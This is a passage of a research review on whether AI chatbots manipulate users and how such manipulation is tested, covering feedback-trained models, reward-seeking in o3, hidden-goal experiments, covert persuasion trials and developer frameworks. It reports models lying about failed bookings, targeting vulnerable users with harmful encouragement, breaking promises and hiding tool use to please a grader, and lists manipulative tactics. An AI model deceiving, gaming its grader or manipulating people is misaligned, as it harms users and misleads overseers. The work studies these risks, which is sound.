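Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small version of Llama on conversations with users simulated by other language models. After each conversation, the user gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model towards the conversations with the best ratings and away from those with the worst, then repeated the process with the new model.

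In one setting, a tool for booking trips failed out of the user's sight. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. In another, the user was wondering whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. When users asked political questions, it learned to agree strongly with whatever opinion they implied, however extreme. The model had shown a fair amount of this sycophancy before the training. Most of the other behaviour was new and appeared after only a few rounds, even though the model had already received safety training.

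The researchers then made the users more realistic. In conversations that resembled therapy, 98 per cent of users rewarded sensible advice. The other 2 per cent rewarded encouragement to do what they already wanted, such as going back to drugs, and their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to tell the groups apart, and it encouraged only the vulnerable users in this way while giving everybody else ordinary advice. The result was the same when the descriptions contained other cues instead of mentioning gullibility.

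The model learned to pick out vulnerable people, without being told to, because this earned the most approval. Encouraging everyone would have lost it the approval of the 98 per cent. The single quantity M in the formula does not capture this possibility. Different things appeal to different people, and a model that can recognise the person can learn a different trick for each. Measuring average quality would hardly reveal the problem, because nearly all the advice was good. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference from the original model.

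Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. The researchers added ordinary safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data. This improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations. They also used GPT‑4o mini to remove harmful conversations before the model could learn from them. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about the booking and started talking users out of the trip instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather. The filter was worse at detecting this kind of influence than obvious deception.

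Simulated users are a serious limitation. Williams and colleagues admit that some of their settings are unrealistic, and real people might not reward a chatbot for encouraging a relapse as reliably as a simulated user instructed to do so. Repeating the experiment on real patients would be unethical. Similar behaviour appeared in models with up to 27 billion parameters, but all of them are small and old by current standards.

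The closest thing to a test on real users is the flattering GPT‑4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025, after adding users' ratings to the reward. It was not a controlled experiment, so it cannot show how much of the flattery came from the ratings. It does make the simulation harder to dismiss. Even Chandna and colleagues, who doubt that ordinary training on paid raters' judgements does much to mislead people, accept that training on users' feedback has already done so in practice. (One of them, Micah Carroll, also led the simulated-user study.)

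### Pleasing the grader

Much of the training of recent models uses an automatic grader instead of human judgement, for instance one that runs tests on a program the model has written. A model can score well by doing the task as its developers intended, or by working out what the grader will reward and producing that. The two approaches look identical from the outside as long as the grader rewards the right things.

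Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model follows its developers' wishes or its grader by changing what it had learned about both. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, generated thousands of fake documents, including memos, news articles and training manuals. In one set, OpenAI's grader rewards finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each set and then gave both copies the same task. The first copy should be more honest if the model follows its developers' wishes, and the second if it follows the grader.

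The documents have to describe both the grader's preferences and the users'. If a model read only that the grader likes a certain style of code, it might adopt that style because it inferred that users like it too. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because models often recognise such a statement as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because the graders would reward that.

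They applied the method to o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, using copies saved at different stages of one training run that targeted only capability, with no safety training. In the main honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could then complete its task only by using it.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
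|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing what the documents said about the grader made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points late in training. The pattern was similar in a second test, which put the model under pressure to falsify a regulatory report, and in neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, averaged over 14 coding tasks. The growing influence was specific to the grader. Late in training, the model sided with the grader more than it had earlier, while its choices between users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law changed comparatively little.

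The 87 per cent does not show that the documents made an honest model dishonest, because the late model already broke its promise about that often before it had seen any of them. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty brought the figure down to 9 per cent. Worryingly, much of the model's honesty seemed to depend on who would reward it.

The increase was also weak or uncertain on some individual tasks, for reasons the researchers don't know. They tested their method on models they had deliberately trained to please a particular party. It usually identified the right party, but for a model trained to please users, it wrongly pointed to the grader on three of four tasks. Since the o3 run left out safety training, the results may not apply to the models people use.

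Models that have learned to cheat on tests give the method some further support. The open model gpt‑oss‑120b followed the grader's preferred coding style by an average margin of 33 percentage points, which rose to 86 points after other researchers trained it to cheat. The same kind of training raised the margin for Kimi K2.5, another open model, only from 2 points to 15, so the size of the effect varies widely.

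The experiment involved deception, though it didn't measure persuasion. In one transcript, the model from late in training decided that the grader would want a finished task, promised the supervisor that it would never use the tool, then used it and didn't mention it. The supervisor did not give the rewards, whereas in the studies of approval, a model misled people because their judgement determined its score. A model that has learned to please a grader could mislead anyone whose trust helps it finish the job, including a user who would never have given the deception a thumbs-up.

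## Can people tell when an AI is manipulating them?

Someone talking to a manipulative chatbot can fail to notice four things: that it is an AI, that it has a goal of its own, which tactic it is using, and that their view has changed. People can notice some of these and miss others. Maya knows that her bank's chatbot is an AI, and she may find the reminders about the midnight discount pushy without suspecting that the bank told the chatbot to sell the risky fund. She could also suspect the bank's motive and still not realise how much keener on the fund she has become.

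### The speaker

Many experiments tell participants that they are talking to an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues did not do so in the policy experiment in which AI beat champion debaters. They also never asked people to guess whether their partner was an AI, because most took part in several conversations and the question could have affected the later ones. People did rate how human their partner seemed, and this rating rose by 7.5 points out of 100 when the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match the debaters. The same change made the AI about 4 points less persuasive, so an operator who wants a chatbot to pass for a person may have to make it less persuasive.

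Recognising that a message comes from an AI may not protect people much. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their effect.

### The goal

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people an assistant with or without a hidden objective. Participants considered either hypothetical purchases, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medicine, or hypothetical emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend or criticism at work. Each situation came with one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases were a suspiciously cheap product that probably didn't exist, one that exceeded the user's budget and needs, and one with a low price but an expensive subscription. The harmful ways of coping were withdrawal, angry venting and self-blame.

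Participants rated the four options, talked to the assistant for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. Every assistant ran on GPT‑4o and received the participant's personality scores. The neutral assistant was instructed to serve the participant's interests. The manipulative one could earn 100 points for steering the participant to a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options and nothing for the good option. A third assistant had the same goal and a list of psychological tactics, including guilt trips, charm and urgency.

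| Assistant | Switched to a harmful option | Found the assistant helpful | Mentioned signs of an ulterior motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: neutral | 28.3% | 97.5% | 0% |
| Purchases: hidden goal | 61.4% | 86.8% | 13.2% |
| Purchases: hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 78.9% | 28.9% |
| Emotional problems: neutral | 12.8% | 87.1% | 2.5% |
| Emotional problems: hidden goal | 42.3% | 86.4% | 8.1% |
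| Emotional problems: hidden goal and tactics | 41.5% | 75.6% | 9.7% |

(The paper's abstract gives 35.8 and 62.3 per cent for the first two purchase figures. The ones in the table match the effect sizes that the paper reports.)

Most people who received harmful advice thought it was helpful. The list of tactics did not make people switch to harmful options more often, but for purchases it doubled the share who mentioned an ulterior motive. The groups had only about 39 people each, so this is a difference of about six people. A guilt trip or a false deadline may be easier to notice than a quiet recommendation. For emotional problems, the differences in suspicion between the three assistants could easily be due to chance.

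Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm, without any special tactics. Their experiment doesn't quite show this, because the manipulative assistant without the list of tactics was still told to consider the weaknesses associated with the user's personality. The result does suggest that a company would need no expertise in psychology to build such an assistant, since GPT‑4o could supply its own methods.

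Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, used questions closer to people's own lives. The 1,035 participants, from the United States and Britain, chose something they might plausibly ask a chatbot about their career, money, privacy, health or relationships. In most of the conversations, GPT‑4o had a hidden goal, which could be harmful, such as making a lonely user depend on it, or benign, such as encouraging the user to find support offline. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

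The researchers built the experiment around PUPPET, their taxonomy of emotional manipulation. The first question in PUPPET is whether an influence is manipulation, which depends on how hidden it is, which weaknesses it exploits and how closely it targets the person. Whether the influence is wrong is a separate question, which depends on factors such as who benefits and whether the person can reverse the decision. The taxonomy lists 17 tactics in three families: appeals to emotion, such as guilt and flattery; tricks of attention, such as scarcity and convenient defaults; and social pressure, such as appeals to authority or popularity. At each turn, the software offered the model one tactic from each family, and the model could use one of the three or none.

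The first version of the paper reports how far people moved towards the hidden goal.

| Assistant | Generic replies | Replies tailored to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful hidden goal | 9.7 points | 10.4 points |
| Benign hidden goal | −2.8 points | −0.4 points |
| No hidden goal | 3.5 points | −0.5 points |

Tailoring made no significant difference, in line with the small effects of personalisation in the political experiments. Shen and colleagues point out that many people probably agreed with the benign statements already, which left little room for their agreement to increase. The gap between harmful and benign goals therefore doesn't mean that bad advice is inherently more convincing.

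The current version of the paper leaves out these averages. It reports that a harmful goal roughly doubled the odds that someone would shift towards the harmful belief, and that people's ratings changed by an average of 15.7 points in either direction. A repeat with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 115 participants gave 15.8 points. The 15.7 and 15.8 figures include people who moved away from the hidden goal and people whose answers merely drifted, so neither measures the size of the manipulation.

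### The tactic

False claims are the simplest tactic to check for, but people seem to be bad at noticing them. In the policy experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate with how strongly the listener felt that their partner had "lied or made things up". The correlation was 0.05, which means that differences in accuracy accounted for about a quarter of 1 per cent of the variation in suspicion. Listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot was also as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

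Poor measurement may partly explain why this correlation is so weak. The fact-checking was automatic and imperfect, and one answer on a slider is a rough guide to what somebody thinks. If half the variation in each measure were noise, the true correlation would be 0.05 / √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.1, still very small. The question was also about lying, and a listener who noticed a false claim might have thought it was an honest mistake. But that wouldn't explain why false claims left people feeling just as well informed.

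Other tactics are harder to identify because people have no fact to look up. Even the two trained annotators who labelled some of Shen and colleagues' conversations chose the same tactic for only 55 per cent of 98 turns. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, interviewed 12 people while developing a warning tool based on the same taxonomy. One had sensed that the chatbot was pushing but said, "I didn't know how". The early version of this chatbot was often so blatant that people recognised its intent without the tool's help, and the researchers made it subtler for their main experiment. How often people notice manipulation therefore depends a good deal on how crude the manipulation is, so no single detection rate will apply to all chatbots.

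### A change in one's own view

Early evidence that people can miss a change in their own opinions came from a study of writing assistants, which suggest text as the user types. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. The suggestions affected what they wrote, according to 500 independent judges, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. Most participants noticed neither the bias nor the influence, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023). Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said there that "the process of co-writing doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded".

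Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) replicated the finding in two further experiments with 2,582 people in total, reported in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*. People's attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and a majority were unaware of the bias. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' March 2026 coverage of the journal publication, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. People tend to have firmer views on the death penalty than on whether social media is good for society, so this is a harder test. The test is not independent, because four of the five original researchers also worked on the new experiments.

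Writers usually search their memory for ideas, but *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people with an AI assistant switched to evaluating and elaborating on the ideas it offered. This suggests why the influence is hard to notice. Someone who has accepted a suggestion, reworded it and added an example has worked on the argument, and may well remember it as their own.

### Why self-reports are weak evidence

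Most of this evidence depends on what people say about their own experience, which can understate or overstate how many were suspicious. Sabour and colleagues counted participants who mentioned the assistant's ulterior motives without being asked, so they missed anyone who was suspicious but didn't say so. Asking directly overcounts suspicion, because the question suggests that something was wrong, and people who distrust all AI will say yes even when the assistant was honest. A high rate of suspicion therefore means little unless it is compared with the rate among people who used an honest assistant.

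People who say a chatbot didn't influence them may be right, since an average shift across a group can come from a minority who changed a lot.

People also can't easily check this by introspection. To know whether the chatbot changed her mind, Maya would have to know what she would have thought that evening without it. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, individual changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points even among people whose assistant had no hidden goal, so a change of 10 points was ordinary. Researchers can detect an average shift of that size by comparing hundreds of people, but they couldn't tell any one participant whether the chatbot was responsible. A person's sincere report that the chatbot did or didn't affect them is therefore partly a guess.

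The belief ratings are self-reports too. Participants may move a slider because they think the researchers expect it, or change their stated opinion without acting on it. Sabour et al. and Shen et al. both acknowledge this problem. Their random assignment helps, but it doesn't show whether participants would have bought the fitness tracker with their own money.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

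The best reason to doubt that undetected AI influence is powerful comes from a field experiment with ordinary chatbot use. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service much like ChatGPT and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After people had used it for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against their position on universal basic income (regular, unconditional payments to everyone). Another 1,106 used an unmodified chatbot, as did the remaining 632, who also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey.

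The researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to mention basic income at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally. They chose this subject because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it is relevant to everyday questions about jobs and money.

They also counted how many people supported a payment of $1,500 a month, to express the results as votes. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved this figure by 1 percentage point in the intended direction (interval −1.6 to 3.7), while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9). A more sensitive measure, which combined three questions, shifted by 0.034 standard deviations after the covert persuasion and 0.36 after the open conversation. On this measure, the interval for the covert effect only just reached zero, so there was probably some effect, but it was about a tenth as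 large as the open conversation's.

The covert chatbot had few opportunities to persuade its users about basic income. After five weeks, only a third of them had seen any mention of the subject. The researchers then added suggested conversation topics and an economics story for all users, but 40 per cent of the covert group still never encountered it. Basic income came up in about 3.4 per cent of the covert group's conversations.

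The argument's rarity explains only part of the difference. The secret instruction raised the share of people who heard the intended argument at least once by 51 percentage points. If it affected only those people, the average effect on them was 0.034 / 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations, which is still far below 0.36. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but their views shifted no more. The argument's brevity probably matters too. The sentences that named basic income totalled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

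People did notice a small difference. On five-point scales, the covert group rated the service 0.13 points higher than the unmodified group did on how much it tried to persuade them, and 0.12 points higher on bias. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they trusted it about as much and used it about as often. These comparisons are better evidence than a count of suspicious people, because the unmodified group shows how people rate an honest chatbot. But we can't tell from them whether a few users realised what the chatbot was doing or many felt vaguely uneasy.

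The open persuader was much easier to spot. People rated it 1.55 standard deviations higher for trying to persuade them than others rated a chat on a neutral topic, yet it shifted their views ten times as far as the covert one did. Recognising that a chatbot is trying to change your mind evidently doesn't stop it from succeeding. Secrecy limited the covert chatbot, which had to be brief and wait for an opening to avoid suspicion. The open conversation was longer and more focused, so the experiment doesn't show that openness itself helps.

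This makes it less plausible that a company could swing an election by quietly adding a line to a popular chatbot's instructions, as many people fear. The chatbot would also have few chances to influence voters. Velez and colleagues cite figures from the AI company Anthropic showing that only about 0.51 per cent of American conversations with its chatbot, Claude, were about elections or voting in the last week of September 2026. A company could make its chatbot raise politics more often or argue harder, but users and outside testers would then be more likely to notice. The fear still has some basis, because a one-point shift would be 10,000 people in every million users, which could decide a close election.

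The result is much less reassuring about advice that people ask for. A chatbot meant to discuss basic income has to wait for an opening, but Maya gives the bank's chatbot one with her first message. In a separate test closer to her situation, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had instructions either to present social media favourably or to give a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations compared with the balanced one, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. In the experiments on purchases and personal problems, the hidden goal also concerned what the user had asked about, so those experiments are a better guide to what a shopping assistant or a bank's chatbot could do.

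Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support, may have even more opportunities, since a lonely user who talks to one every evening gives it a new chance each time to encourage dependence. Eight weeks of occasional remarks about economic policy are weak evidence about such relationships, or about an assistant that someone has relied on for years. The participants had used the chatbot for only four weeks when the covert persuasion began, and the consent form had warned them that they might encounter persuasive information. Those who trusted it more did seem to move further, by 0.060 standard deviations compared with 0.021, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers also changed only the chatbot's instructions, so they did not test a model trained to persuade.

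The people most at risk are largely missing from the evidence. To protect participants, Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone who reported a mental or physical health condition, and Shen and colleagues avoided high-stakes subjects such as self-harm. When researchers trained a model on simulated users' approval, it learned to give harmful encouragement mainly to the 2 per cent of those users who were vulnerable. An experiment that screens out such people might find nothing wrong with that model.

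## How are models tested for manipulation?

If users often miss manipulation, developers can't rely on complaints to reveal it. They can search a model's messages for manipulative tactics, or measure how those messages change what people believe and do. Akbulut and colleagues did both in nine experiments on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India.

### The Google DeepMind experiments

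Each country had one experiment on public policy, one on finance and one on health. British participants in the policy experiment might discuss whether the police should use live facial recognition in public. The finance experiment used the fund-splitting task described earlier. Participants in the health experiment compared two invented supplements, such as a sleeping tablet that worked within 20 minutes but left many users groggy the next morning, and a slower one with few side effects.

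The researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups. Two groups talked for at least five exchanges to a Gemini model that had a covert goal, such as getting people to put more money in the risky fund. For one of these groups, the researchers also told the model to use particular manipulative tactics. For the other, they specified no tactics and told it not to invent information or deceive anyone. This second setup is close to Maya's situation, since her bank told its chatbot which fund to favour but not how. The third group read six one-sided information cards instead of talking to a model.

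Afterwards, participants could back their views with money by donating part of a bonus to a campaign group, staking an extra £1 on their chosen investments, or exchanging some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The researchers explained at the end that the campaign groups, investments and supplements were all fictional.

| | Cards | Covert goal only | Covert goal and manipulative tactics |
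|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: switched funds | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: staked the extra money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The rows on switching include only people who had initially favoured the other side. Of the three money outcomes, only the finance one differed significantly between the groups. That result is hard to interpret because people staked the £1 on whatever split they had chosen, even if it ignored the model's advice. The chatbot may simply have made them more confident. The stake could double, stay the same or halve. If those results were equally likely, it would return about £1.17 on average, so investing it would not be harmful on average.

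Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the model was most effective in finance and least effective in health. This ranking depends heavily on how people responded to the cards, which were the comparison for the model. Among people who had no initial preference or already leaned towards the option the model was promoting, 59 per cent became much more committed to it after talking to the manipulative model in the health experiments, compared with 49 per cent in finance. With the cards alone, 58 per cent did so in health but only 17 per cent in finance. The odds ratio between the model and the cards was therefore 1.04 in health and 4.76 in finance.

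The researchers recognise this problem and point out that the health cards looked like reviews from other users, which people may have found more convincing than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards. Participants also found the health chatbot less helpful and more repetitive, perhaps because its safety training made it stick closely to the information it had been given. The results therefore don't show that people are generally safe from AI manipulation about their health.

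Results also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to act on their views even though their beliefs had strengthened less. A developer that tested a model only on Americans could easily misjudge its effect elsewhere.

### More tactics, but not much more influence

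To measure propensity, the researchers looked for eight tactics: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, attacks on an out-group, casting doubt on other people or institutions, making users doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. Another language model checked every reply from the policy experiments for these tactics. It found at least one tactic in 30.3 per cent of replies when the researchers had told Gemini to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when they had given Gemini only the goal.

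The lower figure still matters because a conversation contains several replies. If the tactics occurred independently, a conversation with five replies would have about a 37 per cent chance (1 − 0.912⁵) of containing at least one. The tactics probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make the true figure lower. Nobody had asked this version of the model to frighten people or make them feel guilty, so a covert goal seems enough to produce some manipulation.

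The central result is that using manipulative tactics more often did not reliably produce more influence. In the policy experiments, the model instructed to manipulate used such tactics in more than three times as many replies as the other version. After talking to it, 49 per cent of people switched sides, compared with 46 per cent for the other version, a difference that was not statistically significant. The tactics may still have helped, since the data are compatible with anything from about 2 percentage points fewer switches to 10 points more.

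The health experiments suggest that manipulation can sometimes make a model more persuasive. After talking to the model instructed to manipulate, 55 per cent of people switched supplements, compared with 41 per cent after talking to the other version. But the researchers did not count the tactics used in these conversations, and the two versions differed in other ways. For example, participants found the manipulative version more knowledgeable and helpful, and it was not told to avoid inventing information.

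Results for individual tactics were also mixed. When the model appealed to fear or guilt, people were less likely to change their beliefs or take the action it promoted. They were more likely to change their beliefs when it attacked an out-group or cast doubt on other sources of information.

Appeals to fear and guilt may not have made the model less persuasive, because it may have turned to them when its other arguments were already failing, as people often do. The researchers did not randomly assign individual tactics, and they described this part of the analysis as exploratory because they had not corrected for the number of correlations they examined. An experiment that randomly told the model when to use guilt would show much more clearly whether guilt backfires.

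The result suggests that using fewer manipulative tactics does not necessarily make a model less influential. A developer could train a model to stop frightening people and find that it changed just as many minds. Counting tactics is still useful, because trying to manipulate someone can be a process harm even if it fails, but counting them can't replace measuring the effect on people.

### What the experiments can't show

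Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it includes fair persuasion. The model with fewer manipulative tactics did almost as well in policy and finance, which suggests much of its influence came from ordinary arguments. This would fit the earlier political experiments, in which supplying information was the most persuasive strategy.

A fourth group could have talked to a chatbot that argued for the same fund fairly and openly stated its goal. Comparing that chatbot's effect with the covert one's would measure manipulation better than comparing a conversation with a set of cards.

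Counting tactics has the opposite problem, because it misses some manipulation. The list of eight leaves out flattery and the selection of true facts to create a false impression. Maya's chatbot could compliment her and show her four favourable facts out of ten without adding to the count, although repeated reminders about the midnight deadline would probably be counted. The chatbot's hidden goal wouldn't count either, even though Akbulut and colleagues' definition of rational persuasion requires transparent goals.

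Participants' opinions of the chatbot would not have filled these gaps. In finance, the researchers asked people whether the chatbot's main priority was helping them make the best decision for themselves. Both versions scored 3.8 out of 5, even though both had covert goals.

The language model that counted the tactics agreed with expert judgements on about 95 per cent of clear examples. It matched people's labels only 57 per cent of the time on a set of replies that an earlier version of it had flagged, which included many borderline cases that people also find difficult. The figures of 30.3 and 8.8 per cent are therefore more reliable for comparing the two versions of the model than for estimating how often either one manipulated people.

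Finally, the researchers could not ethically expose anyone to serious harm, so nobody risked their savings or took a dangerous supplement, and the model steered some people towards the safer fund. People might be more careful with real savings, or easier to manipulate when they are ill or frightened, and the experiments don't show which effect would be larger. Each participant also had only one typed conversation.

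*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the study, warns that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. The company is looking for ethical ways to test conversations about deeply held personal beliefs. It also plans to study audio, video, images and AI agents.

### Simulated victims

Many tests of manipulation don't involve people, because simulated users can't be harmed, cost little and are available in any number. The simplest tests don't need a simulated user either. DarkBench, for example, gives a model single prompts and checks its replies for manipulative design patterns, such as sycophancy and attempts to keep the user talking. This is a quick way to compare models, but it can't detect tactics that develop over a conversation.

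Some tests use longer simulated conversations. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 situations, including shopping, career decisions and emotional support. Each model received a hidden objective and a description of the user's weaknesses, then exchanged four rounds of messages with GPT‑4o, which played the user. The model had to write down its strategy before each reply. Another copy of GPT‑4o read these notes and the conversation, then scored the model from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulative strategies.

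Four models averaged more than 30 points out of 150: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6‑Plus and DeepSeek‑V3.2. GPT‑5.4 scored lower despite being about as capable, so a capable model isn't necessarily manipulative. Vague answers and agreement with the user's mistakes were more common early in the conversations, fabricated facts and false authority in the middle, and emotional pressure near the end. The judge never found a model flatly denying what a user experienced, or sticking to an error after the user pointed it out.

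The judge's instructions probably raised the scores. They were to identify as many strategies as possible, to count even one superfluous sentence of empathy, and not to give a zero lightly. The judge's scores correlated only 0.46 with those of human annotators.

The scoring may also have mistaken neutrality for manipulation. When Yue and colleagues told DeepSeek‑V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, its scores for emotional blackmail and encouraging dependence each fell by more than a point, but its score for hiding an agenda behind apparent neutrality rose. They suggest that the rise reflects more cautious wording and not necessarily more harm.

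The bigger problem is that the researchers told the simulated user it had a 30 to 60 per cent chance of wavering whenever the AI targeted its weaknesses, which built part of the result into the experiment. This undermines apparently strong evidence that the tactics worked. The judge also rated how well each user resisted manipulation, and this rating had a correlation of −0.89 with the manipulation score across 65 averages, one for each model in each type of situation. The same judge gave both scores after reading the same conversation, so if it thought a conversation was manipulative, it may have been more inclined to see the user as weak.

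Different tactics seem to work on simulated and real people. Among CogManip's simulated users, emotional blackmail, which includes amplifying the user's fears, had the strongest association with giving in. Among Akbulut and colleagues' human participants, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. The two studies defined their tactics differently, and neither shows cause and effect. But a developer who had only the simulation might focus on tactics that matter less with real people.

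A model's ranking on one manipulation test can be a poor guide to its ranking on another. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had ten models try to change another model's opinion and, in a separate test, its vote. Doubao‑Seed‑1.8 had the lowest success rate at changing opinions (82.2 per cent) but the highest at changing votes (94.4 per cent). Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 98.8 per cent of the time with opinions and 77.4 per cent with votes.

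The score also depends on who is being persuaded. The Shanghai researchers trained Qwen‑2.5‑32b, an open model, to resist persuasion. They first had it imitate people's reasoning in 9,566 records of human behaviour, then rewarded it for keeping its position on subjects where it had a strong opinion. The average shift caused by eight persuading models fell by 49 per cent, from 3.29 to 1.68 on the researchers' scale, although the persuaders were no less manipulative than before. Because the training rewarded the model for keeping its position, it may have made the model less likely to accept good arguments as well as bad ones.

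A simulated user can even affect how often the tested model tries to manipulate. Akbulut and colleagues also ran simulated versions of their policy conversations, in which another model played participants with different levels of expertise and resistance. The judge found manipulative tactics in 64.5 per cent of replies when the model was instructed to manipulate and in 22.3 per cent when it was only given a goal. Both rates were more than twice those with real people. The three conditions still ranked in the same order as with real people, with a rate of only 1.9 per cent when the model was simply helping someone decide.

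Simulations are a reasonable way to test whether a model will use a manipulative tactic and whether a new version uses it more than the last. But they can't establish how many people would be persuaded, whether those people would notice the manipulation, or what would happen to them afterwards. For that, simulated people would need to talk realistically and also change their minds for the same reasons and about as often as real people do. Researchers can check this only by running at least some of the same tests on people.

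### What developers do with the results

Google DeepMind uses tests like these to judge whether a model needs extra safeguards. In September 2025, it introduced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025) and told Axios that it had developed new evaluations, including some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), last updated in April, a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, to an extent that could reasonably be expected to cause severe additional harm. The company describes the level as exploratory and says it may change substantially.

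Google also sets a lower "alert threshold", meant to give warning before a model becomes that capable. If a model reaches this threshold, the company assesses how close it is to the critical level and plans a response. The response may be to change the alert threshold, if the company decides that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still far away. Before public release, a model that reaches the critical level needs internal approval and a safety case, a structured argument that its risks are acceptable. When deciding whether to approve the release, Google can consider whether competitors already offer equally capable models with weaker protections.

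The framework doesn't specify an odds ratio or number of manipulative replies that would trigger the alert. A threshold would be hard to choose because an odds ratio of 3.44 in a task with imaginary money can't easily be converted into an amount of harm. Nobody knows how many people would use such a model for manipulation, or how many of its victims would lose something important.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers harmful manipulation along with weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. Akbulut and colleagues' paper, published in March 2026, gives fuller results for the same model and adds the counts of manipulative tactics. Google has since released newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the four highest-scoring models in CogManip.

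OpenAI originally tracked persuasion as one of four categories of risk, alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy, but removed it in April 2025. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

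OpenAI says that persuasion doesn't meet these criteria, but doesn't specify which ones it fails. It argues that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It said it would instead rely on its rules for how models should behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations.

This argument has some merit, because most of the persuasive effect of a single conversation fades within months and other people can argue back, so the harm is not usually immediate or impossible to remedy. Google gives similar reasons for not recommending stricter protection against theft of such a model, saying that the harm would develop relatively slowly and that society could defend itself. The two companies therefore seem to disagree less about the danger than about whether to keep a formal threshold for it. If OpenAI's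 objection was that nobody could measure the risk, Akbulut and colleagues have since partly answered it, though they measured influence on individuals and not large-scale harm.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI had not even made persuasion a "research category". OpenAI uses that label for capabilities that don't meet the criteria but need more study. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a further framework explaining how its practices fit Californian law and the EU's code of practice, which covers harmful manipulation. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

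Both companies' criteria concern harm on a very large scale, and Google's threshold for manipulation applies only to deliberate misuse. Ten days after OpenAI published its revised framework, it released the flattering update to GPT‑4o, which it soon had to withdraw. The update would probably not have met either company's threshold, because nobody had set out to misuse the model and its effect on any one user may have been small.

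## Would evaluators skilled at resisting persuasion detect more?

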